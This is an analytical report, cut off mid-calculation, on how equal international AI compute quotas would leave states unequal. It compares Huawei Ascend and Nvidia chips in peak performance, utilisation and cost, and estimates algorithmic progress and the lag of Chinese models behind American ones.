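# Equal compute quotas for states with unequal chips and algorithms

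## What does an equal compute quota make equal?

A compute quota limits the computing power that a state may hold or use for artificial intelligence (AI). Under an equal quota, every state in an agreement gets the same limit, measured in a common unit. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI systems have proposed several international agreements that would restrict computing power. None is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight that have not been implemented.

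States with equal compute quotas can still end up with unequal AI. One state's chips may do more useful computation than another's, and one state's laboratories may build a more capable system with the same amount of computation. How much of this inequality remains depends on what the quota counts.

### Compute, chips and operations

"Compute" can mean either computing hardware or the amount of calculation it performs. In AI, the hardware consists mainly of specialised chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which carry out huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Developers of advanced AI typically run tens of thousands of these chips together in large data centres.

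Engineers measure calculation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is how many of these steps it performs each second, written FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares FLOP to the distance a car travels, FLOP/s to its speed, and the figure on a chip's specification sheet to its top speed. Nvidia's A100, an older chip, has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. (Numbers stored in fewer bits are less precise but quicker to process.) *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one A100 running at that speed for a week would perform 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

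AI developers use compute for training and inference. In training, they expose a model, which is a very large set of numerical values, to data and adjust the values until the model performs well. In inference, people use the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and one inference about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup>, a trillion times less. But a popular model has hundreds of millions of users, and its inference can add up to more compute than its training did. A quota that covers only training therefore leaves out much of what a state does with its chips.

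### Why proposals limit compute and not something else

AI systems also depend on data, algorithms (the methods that turn data and compute into a working model) and skilled people. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) rated compute and these three inputs on how easily a regulator could detect them, keep someone from using them and measure them, and on how few suppliers control them. They rated compute "high" on all four. They rated algorithms "low" on detection and exclusion, since anyone can easily copy a published method, and talent "low" on measurement.

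A chip is a physical object that only one user can use at a time, and very few companies can make an advanced one. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines the process requires, and that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with the chips. Compute is also expensive. Nvidia sold roughly $90 billion worth of AI chips from the start of 2022 to the middle of 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The high price keeps the number of large buyers small and makes sales traceable in company accounts.

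Outsiders may not be able to count a whole state's chips as "easily", to use Sastry and colleagues' word, as those in a warehouse. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up domestic production, legal imports, smuggled chips and remote access to foreign data centres. It estimates China's compute at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. An agreement could narrow that range with declarations and inspections, but nobody could run a quota on public estimates this uncertain.

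A deeper limitation is that compute is an input, while governments worry about the output. Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine. A quota relies more heavily on the proxy, because it treats a given amount of compute as a given amount of AI.

### Five factors between a chip and a capable model

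The relation between the hardware a state holds and the AI it can build comes down to a product of five terms:

effective compute = number of chips × peak performance × utilisation × time × algorithmic multiplier

The first four give the number of operations the chips actually perform. Researchers routinely use that part of the formula to estimate how much compute went into a model, as in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) and *Estimation*, Epoch AI's documentation for its database of AI models.

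If everything else is the same, 20,000 chips do twice the work of 10,000. A chip's peak performance is the speed in FLOP/s it would reach if data always arrived on time, so a chip rated at 1,000 trillion FLOP/s could at best do the work of two rated at 500 trillion.

Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a real job achieves. It falls well below 100% because processors sit idle while data moves between memory and chip, or between chips. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs. At 40%, the A100 above would perform about 7.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in its week instead of 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Utilisation depends partly on the hardware and partly on how well engineers divide the work among thousands of chips, so two laboratories with identical chips can achieve different rates. The number of operations also grows in proportion to time, measured as the number of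 seconds the chips run.

Epoch AI estimates the compute used to train iGPT-L, an image-generating model that OpenAI trained in 2020. The training took about 2,500 chip-days (the number of chips multiplied by the days they ran) on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. With an assumed utilisation of 30% of that peak, the total is 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. A calculation that used the peak alone would give 2.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, more than three times as much.

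The algorithmic multiplier measures how much a laboratory gets out of those operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines the algorithmic efficiency of training by the compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance, and the multiplier compares two laboratories on that measure. If one laboratory needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to reach a capability and another needs 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the first has a multiplier of 3 relative to the second, and each of its operations counts as three of the other's. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used the term "effective compute" to combine hardware growth and algorithmic progress over several years. This report uses the term to compare laboratories at a single moment. The comparison always requires a reference laboratory, whose multiplier is 1, and a capability on which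 to compare them.

Some of the multiplier comes from work that adds little to the count of operations. After the main training run, developers refine a model and give it tools or better ways of working through a problem. Heim and Koessler cite studies that found gains from such enhancements equivalent to up to 5 to 20 times more training compute. Fine-tuning, one of the main techniques, usually took about 1% of the compute of the main run when they wrote in 2024. Two laboratories could therefore report nearly the same number of FLOP but have models with very different abilities.

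### What each quota unit leaves unequal

A quota could count chips. Chips are the simplest unit to inspect but also the crudest, because a state with fast chips is allowed the same number as a state with slow ones. Peak performance, utilisation and algorithms all remain unequal.

A quota could instead count rated performance, the total peak performance of all a state's chips. States with slower chips could then hold more of them. One of the two measures in common use is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines it as a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a quota of one million would allow a million H100s or about 435,000 TPUv7s.

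The other measure, total processing performance (TPP), comes from US export controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The bureau's 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, defines TPP as a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

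These two measures can rank the same chips differently. Suppose one chip performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 500 trillion at 16 bits, while another performs 500 trillion at 16 bits and has no 8-bit mode. Both have a TPP of 8,000. Epoch AI uses the 16-bit figure for a chip without an 8-bit mode, so the second chip counts for half as much as the first in H100-equivalents. Which measure is fairer depends on whether a laboratory trains with 16-bit numbers, at which the chips are equally fast, or with 8-bit numbers, at which the first is faster. Negotiators who agreed to count rated performance would still have to agree on a bit length.

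Neither measure includes memory, although slow memory is one reason utilisation falls. US officials seem to have recognised the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which governs sales of certain chips to China, caps both TPP and memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between memory and processor).

The third option is to count operations actually performed. A state with slow or poorly used chips can use more chips, or run them for longer, until it has performed the same number of FLOP as the other states. This leaves only the algorithmic multiplier unequal.

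An invented example shows how the gap shrinks. State A's chips have a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s and run at 40% utilisation, and its laboratories have a multiplier of 2. State B's chips have a peak of 500 trillion FLOP/s and run at 30% utilisation, and its laboratories have a multiplier of 1. Both states use their whole quota and keep their chips running all year, so time cancels out.

| Quota unit | Factors left unequal | A's operations relative to B's | A's effective compute relative to B's |
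|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Peak performance, utilisation, algorithms | 2.7 times | 5.3 times |
| Rated performance | Utilisation, algorithms | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| Operations performed | Algorithms | Equal | 2 times |

State B pays for the extra chips, buildings and electricity that the improvement requires. To reach its limit, it needs twice as many chips as A under the rated-performance quota, and about 2.7 times as many under the operations quota if both states run their chips all year. If B cannot make or buy that many, it never reaches its limit, and the formal equality does little for it.

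The units that equalise more are also harder to check. An inspector can count chips and look up their ratings. To count operations, the inspector must know what the chips did all year, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that do not yet meet the standard an agreement would need. Heim and Koessler note that cloud companies can already verify how much compute a customer used, but that no standard method exists for measuring a model's training compute. A quota in effective compute would remove the last inequality by definition, but someone would have to measure the multiplier, and Heim and Koessler judge effective compute much harder to measure than training compute.

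### Hardware held, operations spent, and whose limit it is

Chip counts and rated performance measure the hardware a state holds, whereas FLOP measure the calculations it has performed. A cap on hardware limits the pace of all AI work, including inference, but it doesn't limit the total compute used to train any one model, because a developer can train for longer. A cap on training operations limits that total but lets a state build as many data centres as it likes for inference.

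Limits also differ in whom they bind. A national quota caps the total compute a state uses and lets its government divide that total among firms, while a limit on single training runs leaves the total uncapped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would cap each run at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, as a proxy for the limit on capabilities that its drafters would prefer. Under that rule alone, a state with ten times the hardware could carry out ten times as many runs.

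Existing laws resemble a quota only in part. The EU's AI Act attaches duties such as notification and safety testing to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but developers may exceed that threshold. As it stood in February 2025, a US export exception, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, allowed each recipient 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 5,400 A100s, so the cap applied to individual buyers. The US rule of January 2026 comes closer to limiting a state, because an exporter must certify that its total shipments of a given chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. This limit is on the number of chips, and one government imposed it on another without an agreement.

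A national quota would also need a rule for deciding which state's quota a chip counts against. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies. US cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and Chinese firms can rent capacity outside China. ChinaTalk's estimate for China includes such remote access. The same chip could therefore count against the state where it is located, the state where its owner has its headquarters or the state whose laboratory is using it.

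## How much less does a Huawei chip deliver than an Nvidia chip?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its Ascend line is the main alternative for Chinese laboratories that cannot get enough Nvidia chips. The make of chip affects both peak performance and utilisation. Engineers can measure utilisation only by running real work on a cluster (a large group of linked chips), and much of the published evidence on Ascend clusters comes from Huawei itself.

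### Peak performance by number format

Huawei's best chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Its successor, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026 and scheduled the 950DT, which has faster memory, for the last quarter of that year. Nvidia first shipped the H100 in 2022. Its B300 belongs to the later Blackwell generation, and Rubin is Blackwell's successor.

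Most of the figures in the table come from Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of Huawei's chips. The B300's 16-bit figure comes from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes training a model on B300s. The entries marked "about" for the 910C and Rubin are estimates derived from Epoch AI's other numbers. Epoch AI counts a projected output of 430,000 910Cs and 1.07 million 950s as 880,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that each 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 H100s. It also expects Nvidia's 4-bit lead over Huawei to reach 17.5 times, which implies roughly 35,000 trillion FLOP/s for Rubin.

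| Chip | Peak performance, trillion FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 780 at 16 bits | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 at 8 bits; 2,000 at 4 bits | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 at 8 bits; 2,000 at 4 bits | 4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 at 16 bits; 1,979 at 8 bits | similar to the 950DT |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 at 16 bits; 13,500 at 4 bits | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 35,000 at 4 bits | 22 |

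At 8 bits, the 950 performs about half as many operations per second as the H100, a chip four years older. At 4 bits, the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950. At 16 bits, it is 4.5 to 5.1 times as fast, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026), by the newsletter Tech Buzz China and the analyst Ryan Cunningham. The gap is wider at 4 bits because Nvidia gave the B300 an unusually fast 4-bit mode, six times as fast as its 16-bit mode.

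A quota measured in total processing performance (TPP) would count this 4-bit mode in full, giving the B300 a score of 54,000 and the 950 a score of 8,000. A laboratory that trains with 16-bit numbers on B300s would then use part of its quota on 4-bit speed that it doesn't need.

Huawei's older 910C counts for about 0.8 H100-equivalents and its newer 950 for about 0.5. Huawei obtained many of the 910C's processors from Taiwan's TSMC, but it expects to rely on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for the 950. It shrank the two pieces of silicon in each chip from about 665 square millimetres apiece to about 400, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect. Despite its higher H100-equivalent count, the 910C cannot process 8-bit floating-point numbers, the format in which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trains its models. DeepSeek has had to convert its models to 8-bit integers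 to run them on 910Cs.

### Memory, links, power and price

The 910C and the 950PR each have 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory and the 950DT has 144 GB, about half as much as a B300. The 950DT also has half the B300's memory bandwidth, so it trails the B300 by much less in memory than in arithmetic.

The 950PR has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. Epoch AI infers that Huawei built the 950PR with a cheaper type of memory because high-bandwidth memory is scarce in China. Huawei designed the chip for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory, so slow memory delays it less. In the next stage, decoding, the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip must read the model's weights from memory again for every token, so the speed of decoding depends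 largely on bandwidth.

Large models also need fast links between chips. A 910C can send 0.4 terabytes per second to its neighbours, a 950 about 1.0, a B300 0.9 and a Rubin chip 1.8. The 950 and B300 figures are not directly comparable. Any of the 72 chips in Nvidia's B300 rack can send data to any other at the full 0.9, even if all of them do so at once, but the speed drops to 0.1 once data leaves the rack. Huawei's 1.0 is the rate at which a chip can send data into a network of up to 8,192 chips, and data for a distant chip must pass through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published measurements of how fast data crosses this larger network.

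Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, the form in which Nvidia sells the B300 in 72-chip racks, and that a 910C uses about three times as much. They estimate that 16,000 Ascends in Huawei's 384-chip systems draw 23 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, so the 950DT's rough parity with the GB300 may not last.

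The gap is also smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT will cost about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, a buyer would get 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar from Nvidia, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar from either company.

### Why delivered work falls short of the peak

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) measured how much time chips lose waiting for data. Engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), on Ascend 910Cs and recorded how the chips spent their time before the software was improved.

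The chips' matrix units were busy roughly 85 to 95% of the time during large matrix multiplications, which account for much of a model's useful arithmetic. Sparse attention, which a model uses to select the earlier parts of a text that matter for the current one, was far less efficient. In its slowest operation, the arithmetic units were busy about 10% of the time because the chips were mostly fetching and rearranging scattered data. Sparse attention took up around a quarter of the chips' computing time.

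Faster arithmetic doesn't help with such operations. In the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, a 950DT can perform 500 operations at 4-bit precision and a B300 about 1,700. If a task needs only 100 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the B300's advantage shrinks from 6.75 times to 2 times, the ratio of their bandwidths.

Communication between chips accounted for 52% of the recorded time in the T-Rex baseline. A model of this size doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among many. Nearly half of the communication time went to combining partial results from chips that had shared a calculation or processed different data. Over a third went to passing results along a chain of chips that held successive layers of the model. Each of the two processors in a 910C has only 64 GB of memory, so engineers must cut the model into more pieces, which adds to the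 communication time.

Software determines how engineers can divide a model and whether chips can calculate while data is in transit. Epoch AI judges Huawei's programming platform, CANN, first released in 2018, to be years behind Nvidia's CUDA. *SLAI T-Rex* gives an idea of how much performance weak software can waste. With a publicly available training recipe, the institute's engineers achieved a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 11.67%. They raised it to 34.22% by dividing the model differently, overlapping more communication with calculation and rewriting slow operations. In one rewrite, they merged a chain of small operations into one and cut its time from 1.48 seconds to 0.17. Ascend 910Cs thus did 2.93 times as much useful work after changes to the software alone.

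Better software also makes a large difference on Nvidia chips. Epoch AI cites a test in which a GB300 rack generated 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Nvidia's advantage is that many more people have already worked on improving software for CUDA. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes how engineers moved two applications from Nvidia chips to Ascends. One application used a language model to judge other models' answers, and the other tested models on medical images and text. The engineers traced failures and hard limits to the chip, the compiler, Huawei's library of operations and its plug-in for a popular inference program. Huawei has tried to make such moves easier by giving the 950 circuits that support CUDA's style of programming.

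Large training runs also lose time to failures. If one chip breaks down, thousands of others may have to stop while engineers restart the run from a saved copy. In the Beam run on B300s, MFU was 21% when training was steady but 18% on average, because the chips ran slowly after each restart. Time when no training happens reduces the total further. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume that a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips makes progress during 40 to 75% of the elapsed time. With an MFU of 30%, such a cluster would perform 12 to 23% of the operations it would perform if it ran constantly at peak performance.

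### Training results on Ascend chips

In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's Pangu Team reported training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascends. It achieved an MFU of 30.0%, up from 18.9% in an earlier configuration with about 4,000. The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token. This saves arithmetic but adds communication, because the chips must send tokens to whichever experts the model selects. The team cut the time that chips spent waiting for their turn in the chain from 19% to 10.5%, and balanced the work among chips more evenly. It had also simulated around 10,000 model designs to find one that suited the hardware, so a laboratory that brought its own design to the same chips might not reach 30%.

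A month earlier, *Pangu Ultra* (2025) described training a 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascends. The model uses all its parameters for every token, so the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token puts its training compute at about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Huawei could therefore complete a very large training run on its own chips by spring 2025.

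Epoch AI writes that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but failed to complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI mentions the episode in a single sentence and doesn't say what went wrong. If the account is accurate, one of China's best laboratories could not yet train its model on Ascends, even though Huawei had succeeded with its own models.

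The T-Rex engineers later got another DeepSeek model to run well on Ascends, but only in post-training, which refines a model after the long main run, called pre-training. The individual steps are similar to those in pre-training, since the engineers adjusted all of the model's parameters, but the runs are much shorter. One run, on a smaller version of the model, took 800 steps on 128 processors and finished without a faulty step. Pre-training can keep tens of thousands of chips busy for weeks, which gives many more opportunities for something to fail.

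Better evidence on pre-training might have come from Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery. In 2026 it announced that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. The model uses about 48 billion parameters per token on average and was trained on over 35 trillion tokens. From these figures, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that training took 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Meituan said it finished the run without going back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

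Meituan did not name the chip, but it said that each one had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that it probably used Huawei's older Ascend 910B, with 64 GB, or something similar. They rule out the 910C because it has 128 GB. But the T-Rex engineers count each of the 910C's two processors as a separate device with 64 GB. If Meituan did the same, it could have used 910Cs, and its 50,000 "chips" could be 25,000 packages. A quota that counts chips would need to specify whether it means processors or packages.

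LongCat can't be used to measure utilisation either, because Meituan has not published how long the run took or what MFU it achieved. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that it took 33 days, but they assume Huawei's MFU figure of 30%. Their calculation therefore shows that Meituan's claim is plausible, but not how efficiently the cluster ran.

MFU was higher on the Huawei 910Cs in the T-Rex work (34%) than on the Nvidia B300s in the Beam run (21%). But a B300's 16-bit peak is 2.9 times as high, so each B300 still did 1.8 times as much useful work, about 470 trillion FLOP/s against 270 trillion. At a more typical MFU of 40%, the middle of the range that Epoch AI gives for large training runs, a B300 would deliver 900 trillion FLOP/s, or 3.4 times as much as the T-Rex engineers got from a 910C. These comparisons involve different models and stages of training, and none of the reports describes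 the same training job on both makes of chip.

### Do four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip?

A widely repeated figure for the gap comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. According to a leaked transcript of a private question-and-answer session with potential investors in July 2026, he said that DeepSeek had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. As far as the published accounts show, he did not specify what kind of work the comparison applied to.

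Tech Buzz China and Cunningham checked the claim by modeling how the chips perform on different tasks. They calculated their ratios from specifications and assumed losses rather than measuring them on working clusters.

| Basis of comparison | Huawei chips needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Raw compute and inference | about 3 to 5 |
| Large-scale training | about 8 to 10 |

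The gap between the chips is smaller in inference than in 4-bit peak performance because decoding depends heavily on memory bandwidth. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a GB300 generates tokens 2.9 to 3.3 times as fast as a 950DT for three Chinese models. So Liang's ratio is reasonable for a company that uses its Huawei chips mainly to serve customers. It would also suit parts of post-training in which a model mostly generates answers for another program to score.

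The training ratio, the least certain of the three, is higher because training depends more on arithmetic, where the 950DT is weakest, and because Tech Buzz China and Cunningham expect Huawei clusters to lose more time to communication and failures. They estimate that 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, to pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They give a theoretical time of about five days for 50,000 GB300s.

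Even for training, Nvidia's lead over the 950DT depends on who is running the Nvidia cluster. Finishing a run of 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in five days would require each GB300 to perform about 1,100 trillion operations per second, half of the B300's 16-bit peak. The B300s in the Beam run averaged about 400 trillion. At that rate the job would take nearly two weeks, and Nvidia's lead would fall from about 10 to one to less than 4 to one. A skilled laboratory might reach the higher speed by training with 8-bit numbers, because the chips' peak speed is higher at that precision.

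This makes any single exchange rate misleading. On the modelled ratios, 40,000 950DTs are equivalent to about 13,000 GB300s for inference, but only 4,000 to 5,000 for training. A state that owns both kinds of chip can therefore lose less performance by using its Huawei chips for inference and its Nvidia chips for training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that two Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek and Moonshot, still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. For such a laboratory, a Huawei chip that takes over inference is more useful than its training performance suggests, because it frees Nvidia capacity for training.

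### Where the gap is heading

Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. US export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does for Rubin. Huawei will have to get most of the improvement from larger chips or from packing more pieces of silicon into each one. Nvidia is also enlarging its chips, and its silicon is denser. Huawei intends to start stacking layers of processor circuits in its Ascend chips in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to.

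Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in peak performance per chip will grow from about 7 times in 2026 to about 17.5 times in 2027. It expects the Ascend 970 to be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. It also expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

This forecast compares peak performance at 4 bits, the format in which Nvidia's lead over the 950 is largest. Rubin's memory bandwidth is only 5.5 times that of the 950DT, and Huawei plans to raise its bandwidth from 4 to 14.4 terabytes per second by the 970. For inference that depends on memory bandwidth, the gap should therefore grow much less than the forecast of 17.5 implies. Better software could also offset some of the growth. Epoch AI thinks CANN could improve quickly if Chinese laboratories train more models on Ascends and report the problems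 they find, but says they still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

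## How far apart are leading and lagging laboratories in their algorithms?

Researchers estimate the gap in algorithms by comparing how capable finished models are with how much compute went into them. They attribute to algorithms any difference in capability that compute doesn't explain. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can compare their algorithms directly, the way engineers compare two chips by running the same job on both, because the companies keep their training methods secret and often don't publish how much compute a model took.

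That difference includes more than algorithms in the strict sense. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the published estimates, prefers the term "software progress" because much of the improvement probably comes from better training data. Developers once trained models on largely uncurated web pages, but they now filter those pages heavily and add text written by other models. The algorithmic multiplier covers gains from better data as well as from better algorithms.

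### Estimating a multiplier

If two models are equally capable, the multiplier is one model's training compute divided by the other's. Such matches are rare, so researchers need a way to convert a difference in capability into a difference in compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this in two steps.

Ho and colleagues first put models on a common scale. Developers test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, but a benchmark that was hard for models in 2022 is too easy for models in 2025, and few models have scores on all the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's score rises from 0 to 100% along an S-shaped curve as its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty increases. They fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which gave each model a single capability number. That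 number was 1.60 for OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, and 2.65 for its GPT-5, from August 2025.

They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from model families, in which one developer had trained models of different sizes in the same way. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, and the average k was 0.168.

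They used the equation to compare models from different years, but it also works for two laboratories. If both train a model with the same compute, any difference in capability must come from b, and

multiplier = exp(difference in capability ÷ k)

A difference of 0.2 units, roughly the spread among the ten best models in their data, gives a multiplier of 3.3. But k was 0.20 for one of Meta's families and 0.12 for another, which would make the multiplier 2.7 or 5.3. The multiplier therefore varies by a factor of two even if everyone agrees on how capable the models are and how much compute they took.

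### Why estimates of yearly progress run from 3 to 60 times

Most published estimates describe how quickly the whole field improves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), for years the standard reference, covered models from 2012 to 2023. Its central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of a little under 3 each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other sources with similar figures, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4 a year.

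Later estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which works out to about 6 times a year. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the highest figures in December 2025, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of a dozen capability levels, the post fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. In the median line, the compute needed fell by 16 times a year. In an average weighted toward the levels the author trusted most, it fell by about 60 times a year.

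| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3 times | 1.8 to 6.4 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, without distilled ones | about 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| Epoch AI | All training; the author's best guess | about 10 times | 2 to 50 times |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 times, for the author's forecast of 20 |

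The figures differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Followers know that the goal is achievable, can use methods that have spread since, and can train on the leading model's outputs (distillation). Ho and colleagues measured progress among the most capable models at each date. They also left out distilled models, whose capability may depend heavily on compute used outside their own final training run. A rate of 60 times a year for followers is compatible with a much lower rate for leaders.

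The estimates also cover different stages of training. The 2024 figure excludes post-training, which has since produced "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. These models need less training compute to reach a given score but more compute for each answer. A commenter on MIRI's post objected that some of the apparent saving had only moved from training to inference, and the author acknowledged that this could make the comparison unfair.

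All of the estimates rest on little data. The slopes of MIRI's lines for individual capability levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, because each line passed through only a handful of models. The same commenter suspected that two models had inflated the result, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers seemed to have made up for mediocre methods with huge amounts of compute. Dropping both lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 times and left the median at 16, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Companies also don't disclose the compute of many leading models, so an efficient model may be missing from the start of a line, which would make the later fall look steeper than it was.

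A more basic difficulty in comparing laboratories is that some of these calculations assume the laboratories are equal. Epoch AI's essay acknowledges that an earlier paper by the same writer treated every laboratory as having equally good software at any given time. The essay cites a critique by the researcher Parker Whitfill, who argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower.

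### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Studies usually measure the gap between countries as a time lag. Epoch AI does so with its Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' scale. In data through December 2025, the most capable model at any time since 2023 was American. Chinese models reached the same level an average of 7 months later, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

The debate revived in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) applied Epoch AI's method to the first test results and gave K3 a score of 155.5. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro, both from earlier that year, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier. Trend lines through all the leading models of each country gave a lag of 6.1 months. These estimates are preliminary because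 they predate any official score for K3, but they fall within the range Epoch AI had already found.

scaling01 found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on another popular index, by the firm Artificial Analysis. Short programming problems and tasks that a model carries out as an agent make up 58% of that index. Moonshot's model is strong in programming and weaker in advanced mathematics, where it scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

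All of these lags measure how long ago the US had a model as good as China's best is now. The time China will need to match today's best US model has to be forecast, and can be longer. Using the same trend lines, scaling01 expected Chinese models to take 11 months to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026.

### Why the lag is not an algorithm gap

A laboratory can fall behind because it has worse algorithms, less compute, or both. Chinese laboratories have had less compute, partly because of export controls and the limits of Huawei's chips. To estimate how much of the lag comes from algorithms, one has to subtract the part that compute explains.

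Suppose the compute used to train the best US models grows 5 times a year and US algorithms improve 3 times a year. Effective compute at the US frontier then grows 15 times a year. Over seven months it grows by

15<sup>7/12</sup> ≈ 4.9 times

A Chinese model that matches the US frontier of seven months ago therefore has 4.9 times less effective compute behind it than the best US model of today. Since effective compute is training compute multiplied by the algorithmic multiplier,

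US multiplier ÷ Chinese multiplier = 4.9 ÷ (US training compute ÷ Chinese training compute)

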